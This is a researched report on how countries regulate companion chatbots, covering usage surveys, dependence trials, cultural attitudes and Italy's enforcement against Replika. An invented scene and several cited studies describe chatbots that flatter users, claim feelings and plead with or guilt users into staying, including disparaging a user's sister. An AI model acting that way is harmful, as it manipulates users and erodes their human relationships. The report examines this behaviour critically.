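# How countries regulate companion chatbots, and how global products respond

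## What companion chatbots are and how the law can reach them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. The user may treat it as a friend, confidant, mentor or lover. It runs on the same kind of large language model as ordinary assistants, a program that composes replies after training on vast amounts of text. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, defines companions by their purpose of "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a companion keeps its character and its memory of the user from one session to the next, whereas an assistant is finished once it has answered the question.

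In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç found that very few countries had put forward legislation specifically for companion chatbots and that the European Union had none, although its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may apply. Much of the regulation so far has therefore come from statutes written for other purposes, and it matters a good deal which products those statutes cover.

### Dedicated apps and ordinary assistants

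Replika and Character.AI are the best-known dedicated apps. Replika's makers market it as a personal "friend" or "partner". It remembers conversations, and users can adjust its appearance and personality. Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*, given for Common Sense Media, says Replika is designed for emotional attachment. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, considers both apps unacceptable for anyone under 18.

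Character.AI lets users talk to many characters instead of a single friend, including fictional people, celebrities, anime figures and characters they write themselves. Robb calls it the most popular companion platform among teenagers. The company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that linked it to teenagers' suicides. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (The Character.AI Team, 2026). In early December it chose a buyer for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which Dent (2026) calls a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that the $24.7 million deal includes 21 million user accounts. State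 regulators are resisting the sale ahead of a court hearing later in December.

People also find company in general-purpose chatbots. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who started using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romance with Theodore, a customised version of Anthropic's assistant Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait.

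Vera's case is hard to legislate for because a law covering products sold as companions would include Replika but not Theodore, while a law covering any chatbot capable of a warm, continuing conversation would include nearly every assistant on the market. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026), who studies emotional AI at Bangor University in Wales, examines this problem in Britain. The government there announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. Nobody has yet defined the second phrase. McStay expects a narrow reading, limited to sexual role-play, to exclude the assistant that a teenager confides in. A broad reading would require Parliament to define warmth in law, and a well-funded developer could then argue that its product fell just outside the definition.

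### The design features regulators object to

Before each reply, a typical companion app gives the language model a description of the character, some notes saved from earlier conversations and the latest messages. The model then writes a plausible continuation of that text. This procedure could produce everything that follows in this invented scene.

Ines is 29 and lives alone. At two in the morning she opens an app and types that she can't sleep. Rowan, the chatbot character she set up four months ago, answers within a second, "Is it the interview? You said your old boss always made you feel small." She says it is, and Rowan tells her that she is the cleverest person it has ever talked to and that the panel would be fools to turn her down. It also says that it has been lonely since lunchtime and that it loves her. When Ines types that she should stop now and ring her sister in the morning,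 Rowan replies, "Already? Your sister never really listens. Stay ten more minutes. I hate it when you go."

The line about the old boss depends on persistent memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Without it, Rowan would have to ask her name every night, and there would be no relationship. But memory also means that a company holds a growing record of users' private conversations. *Talking to machines*, a study by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, found that 32% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it.

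Rowan's loneliness is a simulated feeling. Whatever one believes about machine consciousness, Rowan could not have missed Ines that afternoon, because a model of this kind doesn't run for her between her messages. Characters in real products make bolder claims. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion characters, "Are you human?" An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI replied, "I am quite human, I assure you; I feel pain, I feel joy". A character on another service, Nastia, said it was "not quite human" but claimed to feel "very much alive in here".

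Engineers call this emulated empathy, and in June 2026 the IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard on it. McStay explains that today's systems can detect a person's emotional state and respond to it, which the standard calls weak empathy. Strong empathy also involves felt concern and responsibility. Emulated empathy is the appearance of strong empathy in a system that has only weak empathy. The remedies include telling users at the start that the empathy is emulated, repeating this during long sessions, and watching for early signs of dependence. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard and wants regulators to adopt it, so his praise for it carries somewhat less weight. But the definition has a clear advantage for lawmakers because it describes a property of a design and so applies to both Replika and ChatGPT.

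Rowan also flatters Ines, which developers call sycophancy. Ines may well be clever, but Rowan would have told her so even if she weren't. A friend who had read her application might have told her which answers to practise.

Constant availability is harder to class as a fault. Human friends can't reply instantly at any hour, and Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) lists round-the-clock access among the main attractions for teenagers. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British study of young adults, suggests that the always-on, non-judgemental manner of these products may comfort people who have no other support, but also cites research warning of dependency. A person can find comfort in a chatbot and be dependent on it at the same time.

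The romantic role, Rowan's "I love you", attracts the most political attention. McStay notes that a ban on sexual role-play with minors is relatively easy to write and to win support for. The plea to stay is less sensational but arguably worse. It makes leaving feel unkind, and the remark about the sister disparages the person Ines was about to turn to. The British government's product-safety guidance for schools already raises concerns about much of this list. McStay cites its warnings about systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or "cultivate personal relationships with users", about sycophancy, and about interactions that prolong use.

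A content filter that checked Rowan's sentences one at a time would flag few of them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, addresses this problem in its discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety educator Children of the Digital Age, concludes that the concern may lie in how an interaction develops over time, so safety tests need to run through extended conversations. How often such conversations end in emotional dependence, meaning a reliance that harms the user or displaces human relationships, is a separate empirical question.

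### How many people use them

Estimates vary about tenfold, mostly because surveys ask about different things.

The largest figures for Britain come from McStay and his Bangor colleague Vian Bakir. Their *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* ran from 7 to 17 November 2025. They screened 1,279 teenagers aged 13 to 18, of whom 270 had never used an AI companion. The other 1,009, about 79%, took the full survey. Of these users, 78% named ChatGPT, and about a third used a companion on most days. Their most common reason was getting advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance or sex was the least common, at about 5%. Just over half (52%) had confided something important or serious to a chatbot at least once. Most of these teenagers don't seem to prefer chatbots to friends. While 32% found the conversations more satisfying than those with real friends, 44% found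 them less satisfying.

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) has newer figures, from an August and September 2026 survey of 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17, with their parents. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The adult figure was 64%. Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily. Asked why, 53% of these users said schoolwork and only 9% said company or someone to talk to, which is roughly 7% of all the online children in the sample.

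*Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions, survey says* (2026, title translated), a Bengali-language bdnews24.com article on the same research, reports that just over a third of respondents aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which could include asking it to behave like a person. In the adult survey of 2,081 people in Great Britain, 12% reported chatting with AI characters and 8% reported using chatbots for mental health.

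The Bangor survey found that 79% of British teenagers had used a companion, while Ofcom found that about 7% of children use one. The age bands differ, but that can't explain much of the gap. The Bangor survey counted ChatGPT as a companion when teenagers reported using it as one, and their main reason was advice. Ofcom asked about company, and a child who asks a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet may not think of that as company. Common Sense Media's survey narrowed the definition further by telling respondents to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. For a regulator, the Ofcom figure is probably the better guide to how many children seek out a companion. The Bangor figure is more useful for estimating how many could be affected by an ordinary assistant with a confiding manner, and by that measure a rule limited to dedicated apps would miss most of the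 use.

Dedicated apps still have large audiences. Novi, a lesser-known character service, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Romance is more common among people slightly older than the Bangor sample. Autonomy found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, about half of those regularly, and one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions.

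### What each legal tool treats as the wrong

A lawyer could find fault with Rowan's conversation in several ways, and each belongs to a different body of law.

Data-protection law prohibits the misuse of personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a valid legal ground for storing what Ines said about her old boss, and it must tell her plainly what it does with that data. These rules apply whether or not Rowan professes love. If an authority finds no valid ground, it can order the company to stop processing the data, which can shut the chatbot down because it can't run without processing conversations.

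Lawsuits and consumer-protection actions depend on showing that a company deceived people or designed its product so badly that it injures them. A court might ask whether the company advertised Rowan as safe when it knew otherwise, or whether the chatbot's pleas for the user to stay were a defect. Such cases usually begin after someone has been harmed, as in the lawsuits that families are now bringing against OpenAI over suicides.

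Several American states list what a companion chatbot must and must not do, so a company can break the law through what its chatbot says or fails to say. New York, for example, requires recurring reminders that the user is talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. If Rowan never gave one, the company would be at fault even if Ines came to no harm.

Rules on attachment, of which China's are the main example, go further and aim to prevent emotional dependence. The company then has to consider how the relationship develops over time, four months in Ines's case, as well as what the chatbot says on a given night.

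A duty of care requires a company to foresee and reduce harm but lets it decide how. eSafety questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that most of them failed to refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to appropriate support, which is the kind of omission a duty of care is meant to correct. The duty's scope is often too narrow. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

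App-store rules and age checks target access by children. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Novi had the age checks that the law requires of sites that allow pornography. Ines, who is 29, would pass any such check, and Rowan could carry on as before.

Some of these rules conflict, so a company may not be able to satisfy them all by following the strictest rule on each point. To notice that Ines is becoming dependent, the company has to keep and analyse conversations that data-protection law requires it to handle sparingly. To treat her differently from a 15-year-old, it has to find out who she is. Countries also disagree more fundamentally about whether an adult's love affair with a machine is the state's business. A company that serves the world with one model has to work out how a single product can obey all of them.

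## What is known about dependence and about national attitudes

Laws against emotional dependence assume that companion chatbots cause it. Separate national rules make the most sense if people in different countries want different things from a chatbot. Researchers have run several large trials to test whether chatbots cause dependence, but there is less evidence on whether what people want differs by country.

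### How researchers measure dependence

Dependence on a chatbot has no physical marker, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they thought they needed it. A separate scale covered problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages health or social life. They also measured loneliness separately from time spent with friends and family, since people can feel lonely even if they have company every day.

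In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Because people can misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot, or just leave. The 44% who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness, at 66 points out of 100 against 36 for the others. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* adds difficulty in limiting use as another sign of dependence.

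These all mainly measure attachment, which can be harmless. A widower who would be upset to lose his chatbot but sees his family as often as before would score high on most of them. Attachment is also common. In a survey of more than 7,000 people in Germany, the United States, China and South Africa, reported in osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*, about a third said they had formed emotional bonds with chatbots. To identify harmful attachment, researchers also have to measure what happens to the user's wellbeing or human relationships.

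### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that companions help comes from a Harvard Business School experiment. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people spent 15 minutes talking to a companion, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after talking to either the companion or the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with only 54 people in the main chatbot group.

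A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot limited to sums, unit conversion and grammar had no effect. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its competence did. This is awkward for regulators, because the emulated empathy they object to seems to be what reduced loneliness.

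The Harvard researchers also followed 676 people for a week. Those who talked to the companion every day felt about 6 points less lonely after a session than before it. But over the week, their loneliness fell at a similar rate to that of a comparison group who only reported their loneliness each day, so the relief from each session doesn't seem to have accumulated.

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned 296 new students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other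 groups. Sam did improve students' mood, and the researchers say that their results don't show chatbots to be harmful. They also think that companions might help isolated people, such as the elderly, more than students surrounded by potential friends.

The comparison may have been slightly biased against Sam. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, describes what appears to be the same trial and notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand. It was also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The review also cites a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion reported higher emotional and general wellbeing than students without it.

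### What four weeks of use does

The OpenAI and MIT trial had 981 participants, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Most showed little dependence, and the average score was 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. At equal levels of use, the voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones.

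People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The association was strongest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). However, participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so a bad month might have led to the extra chatting rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier. Four of the authors worked for OpenAI, though the paper is open about these limits.

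Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a chatbot's character. They took one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that makes the model's replies friendlier when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They used it to make five versions, from very cold to very warm. The friendlier versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

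Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100, and the wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Addiction researchers describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed it. The team estimates that one more person will develop the pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discusses emotional topics instead of politics.

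These estimates are probably the closest thing regulators have to a measured risk of dependence, but they are based on trends in people's self-ratings over a single month and are not diagnoses. On average, the warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than political ones did, a very small difference.

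Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the warmest setting. The warmest version seems to have put people off. The team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat more than halfway to that peak, so a law that prohibited only extravagant declarations of love might still allow the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which is surprising given how heavily companion apps rely on memory. A month may be too short for shared history to have much effect.

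### Cause, correlation and slow harm

A survey that finds companion chatbot users lonelier than other people doesn't show whether the chatbot made them lonely, loneliness led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a breakup, caused both. Ines, who lives alone, might well have scored high for loneliness before she installed the app.

Surveys of this kind have also produced conflicting results. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. Companions may also both help and harm the same person. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds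 AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions could improve users' mental health and weaken their offline relationships.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly over a year, which helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. The study had 2,149 participants in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 of them completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. On a single question about emotional isolation, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more subsequently felt more isolated. On a broader measure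 of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral. The claim that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore fairly well supported, but it is much less certain that chatbots make them lonelier.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who already used the companion app Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start predicted heavy use later, which was associated with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and early use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. The researchers suggest that chatbots displaced time with other people. But they asked about in-person contact only in the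 second survey, so it is equally possible that people who were already seeing less of their friends talked to chatbots more. The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey, which makes serious harm harder to detect.

Randomised trials can establish cause, but they have been short. Four weeks is long enough to show a change in mood or attachment, but too short to show whether people lose friends through lack of contact. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that duration matters, since a single conversation with a warm model had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, while a month of conversations did. Paid volunteers who talk to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day may also differ from people who choose a character themselves and talk to it for hours. Short trials could also miss slow benefits, such as a shy person practising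 on a chatbot and later making friends.

The trials were also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a companion contributed to a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would probably include no such case and could find no average effect. The trials suggest that a few minutes of use a day is unlikely to harm most adults, but they provide little evidence about the suicides at issue in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. They did not test children, the group legislators most want to protect.

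### Replies that keep users from leaving

Companion apps often try to keep users from leaving, with replies like "Already?" when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps, each ending in a goodbye, and classified the apps' replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for wellness, used none in 200 conversations.

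The manipulative replies varied widely. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host might, but 13% of them involved restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large mainly because the neutral group sent almost no further messages. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people carried on. In a sample of the conversations that continued,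 three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

Staying an extra minute isn't dependence, but the experiment is still strong evidence for a narrower rule against obstructing goodbyes, because the tactic affected users' behaviour without giving them anything they enjoyed. The Flourish result also suggests that a companion can do without the tactic. A further experiment found that these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so companies might also have a commercial reason to drop them.

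Over a longer relationship, a chatbot's apparent needs may matter more than a single plea. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt responsible for their companions' emotional wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked for reassurance that she loved him. When another woman's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the concert was to her. These accounts show how a companion might distance a user from other people, though interviews can't measure how common such behaviour is.

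### How far attitudes differ between countries

*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports some support for the common belief that East Asians accept chatbot friends more readily than Westerners do. It covers two studies with 1,659 participants. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot and to a human. Those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the human, than those with a European background. They also approved more of someone else forming a social bond with a chatbot. The second study compared adults in China, Japan and the United States. The paper links the cultural difference to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.

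Imagining a conversation is different from having one, and PsyPost notes that earlier research on East and West had mixed results. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* used about a million social media posts and reported results similar to those of Folk's team. Chinese posts were generally positive about chatbots and similar agents, while American posts were more ambivalent and treated them more as tools. However, people who post about chatbots are not a representative sample of either country.

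The division between East and West looks less clear when people actually use a chatbot. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to one for about four minutes in their own language, then rate how humanlike it seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.98 among participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among those in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany.

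The gap between the two groups was 0.69 points, but the standard deviation within each was about 1.2. The group a person's country belonged to therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings, and the rest is variation among people within the same group. The measure is limited because someone may find a chatbot humanlike and still disapprove of marrying one. The study also had no participants from China.

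Countries might still differ in how people respond to a particular design. In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, emojis, a warmer manner and varied response times. It seemed clearly more humanlike to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the effect was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. The researchers conclude that rules should adapt to culture, a strong conclusion given that they call their country comparisons exploratory. *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant difference in how people in four countries, including the United States, Britain and Nigeria, reacted to companion-like behaviour. Participants' general opinions of chatbots did differ by country, with the highest ratings in Nigeria.

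Countries may differ more over romance with chatbots than over friendship with them. The pollster YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong about "AI intimacy companions", which ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. Spill quotes YouGov's description of "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets", with Asian respondents apparently more accepting. Attitudes also varied by age. Among people aged 18 to 24, 48% thought that such companions would make people happier through emotional support in the next decade. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) puts the share at a quarter among those aged 55 and over. National averages therefore hide a large gap between generations, and lawmakers tend to belong to the older ones.

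### Whether strict laws follow public attitudes

Laws on companion chatbots do not simply follow public attitudes. People in China appear fairly warm towards chatbots, both in the study by Folk, Wu and Heine and on social media, yet in July 2026 China brought in the broadest rules anywhere against emotional dependence on them. Americans seem more ambivalent, but US state laws leave adults much freer to have a relationship with a chatbot.

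One possible explanation is that officials worry about AI partners because people like them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) connects the Chinese rules with the country's falling population. Annual births have nearly halved since 2016, and a government that wants more marriages and children has a reason to discourage popular substitutes for human partners. This is an inference about motive, and a wish to protect vulnerable users could have produced many of the same rules.

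People can like a technology and still want the state to control it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical on both counts. China isn't in Southeast Asia, but its rules would be less puzzling if people there held the same two attitudes. The studies that found warmth towards chatbots in China measured feelings about the technology, which are a poor guide to whether people would vote to restrict it.

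## Data-protection orders against companion apps

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to force Replika out of the country. The GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the European Union, wherever the company is based. The Garante did not rely on a chatbot law or show that any user had become dependent on a chatbot. The case against Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, is now nearly four years old and still in the courts.

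### How a data order becomes a ban

The Garante's urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), first cites press reports that journalists had tested Replika and found no filter for children and replies quite unsuited to their age. The Garante's own checks found that the sign-up page asked for a name, an email address and a gender but no age, and that users who said they were under 18 could keep chatting. Luka's published age rules were also inconsistent. The main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while its terms of service barred only under-13s and let older minors in with a parent's permission.

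The legal argument made by the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, began with Replika's privacy policy, which left out essential information about how Luka, the app's developer, used personal data, especially children's. The GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, including the user's consent, the performance of a contract and the company's "legitimate interest". The Garante couldn't tell from the policy which ground Luka was using. It ruled out a contract as the ground for processing children's data, because minors in Italy can't validly agree to a contract that gives away so much of their data.

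The order required Luka to immediately limit its processing of personal data of users in Italy. It did not mention closing the app, but "processing" in the GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including receiving, storing and reading it, so Replika could no longer answer users in Italy. Luka blocked the app and the website there, and the Garante later described the measure in a press release as the blocking of the application.

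Luka's sign-up form did not ask users' ages, so the company had no means of telling adults from children. The Garante's order therefore covered everyone in Italy, and adults who had talked to the same companion for years lost it.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure that requires the full board to ratify such measures within thirty days. Few other legal tools can remove a product from a country so quickly. Luka risked criminal penalties as well as fines if it defied the order.

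### Six conditions for reopening

Luka asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the order, and the two sides met at a hearing on 31 May. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, which it restates in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to:

1. show an updated privacy policy to all users in Italy before they registered or used the service;
2. put an age gate on every registration page;
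3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a minor whom the gate had turned away couldn't simply type a different date of birth;
4. give users in Italy an easy way to exercise their data rights, including the rights to see, correct and erase their data and to object to its use;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that would analyse users' language and block those who seemed too young;
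6. submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

The first four requirements were due by 28 July 2023, and the two plans were due fifteen days before Replika reopened to Italians. Three of the six requirements concern age, and none would have stopped a Replika from telling an adult that it loved them. Only the last concerns what a Replika says, and it leaves users to decide what counts as inappropriate.

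Luka offered more than the Garante later required. Eight days before the June decision, the company promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and limit romance to a paid version, where the payment card would serve as a second age check. The threat of a continued ban seems to have influenced the chatbot's character more than the formal conditions did.

### The breaches behind the €5 million fine

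The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing, and so left most of the findings uncontested. On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million for breaches that it dated to 2 February 2023, the day of the urgent order.

The regulator found first that Luka had not identified its legal grounds. Replika's privacy policy said that Luka used data when the service required it, when the user had consented or when the law otherwise authorised it, but did not connect any of these grounds to a particular use. Luka used conversations to write replies and used parts of them to improve its language model. The policy gave no ground at all for the second use. Luka later produced an internal risk assessment that named a contract as the ground for the conversations and legitimate interest as the ground for improving the model. The assessment had no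 date or signature, so it couldn't prove that Luka had identified these grounds before February 2023. It also lacked the test that the GDPR requires for legitimate interest, in which a company weighs its own interest against the user's.

This finding is narrow. The Garante faulted Luka for not stating early enough its legal grounds for processing users' data, and postponed deciding whether those grounds were valid. If it had held that a contract can't justify processing someone's intimate conversations, every companion app in Europe would have been in difficulty. As it stands, the finding doesn't threaten competitors that document their legal grounds on time.

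The privacy policy also breached transparency rules. In February 2023 it was available only in English, did not make clear that Replika was for adults, and gave no retention period for user data. Its wording also implied that Luka might transfer data to the United States and make automated decisions with legal effects on users, both of which Luka denied. For a companion chatbot, the missing retention period matters most. Luka told the Garante that it kept conversations long enough to provide "a seamless conversation experience", meaning as long as the character needed to remember them. Users could reasonably want to know how long that was.

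The Garante found that Luka had broken the GDPR's principle of data minimisation by failing to keep children off Replika. Under this principle, a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said that Replika was for adults, so it did not need any of the data it held about children. The Garante also found that Luka had not assessed the risks to minors in advance or designed the service around them, as two other GDPR articles require, and cited cases of self-harm that foreign media had linked to the chatbot. Luka claimed that its mobile app had had an age gate before February 2023, but the Garante found no age check at registration or afterwards.

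The Garante dropped one of its charges against Luka, that it had broken the rules on children's consent, on the ground that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors". That is hard to reconcile with the Garante's own 2023 order, which recorded that the terms of service allowed minors over 13 with parental permission. It is also odd that the Garante counted children as users when it measured how much unnecessary data Luka held, but not when it asked whether anyone had consented on their behalf.

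The 2023 order cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives special protection to data about health, sex life, religion and similar matters. People tell companion chatbots about all of these. Luka argued that users volunteer such details, and that volunteering them amounts to explicit consent. If so, Article 9 hardly restricts companion chatbots. Otherwise, they may all need a separate and much clearer form of consent. The Garante never resolved this potentially larger issue, because the 2024 charges left out Article 9.

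### Why the age gate failed

By 2025 Luka had an age gate, and the Garante's technical staff tried to get round it. They found three faults.

The first flaw was that users could change their date of birth in their profile after signing up, and Luka didn't check the change. A 14-year-old could register as an adult, later enter their real age and keep their companion.

The cooling-off period was supposed to lock out a rejected user for 24 hours. Luka enforced it by recognising the user's account details and by storing a cookie in their browser, a small file that identifies a returning visitor. A private browsing window does not carry over existing cookies, so a child could open one, enter a different email address, even an invented one, and immediately try again with a date of birth that made them old enough to pass the age check.

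The language analysis was triggered only when a user said explicitly that they were under 18. Mentioning a maths test or a school bus did not trigger it. Even then, an explicit statement only led the app to prompt the user to confirm that they were over 18.

All three faults come from relying on what users say about themselves. The Garante's conditions required an age gate and a plan, but did not clearly require a stronger check. The Garante acknowledged that Europe had no agreed standard for checking age, but said this did not excuse Luka from trying. It gave the company thirty days to fix the age gate and the remaining defects in the privacy policy, which was still available only in English more than two years after the original order.

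### How large the fine was, and what it left open

The Garante's published decision leaves out how it calculated the €5 million fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for exposing children to sexual content and how much for a badly written privacy policy. The GDPR caps fines for breaches of its basic principles at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Within that limit, authorities consider factors such as the seriousness and length of the breach, negligence, and what the company did to put matters right. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* ranks the fine 16th of 543 in Italy and 74th of 3,051 under the GDPR as a whole, so it was large but not extraordinary.

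The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. In a May 2025 press release, *AI*, the Garante said it had asked Luka what kinds of personal data it used, how it assessed the risks, and whether it anonymized the data. Luka had already given a partial account, saying that it trained on users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", on their satisfaction ratings, and on short snippets of conversation that gave the reactions context. Luka said it used no personal data for training because it removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets.

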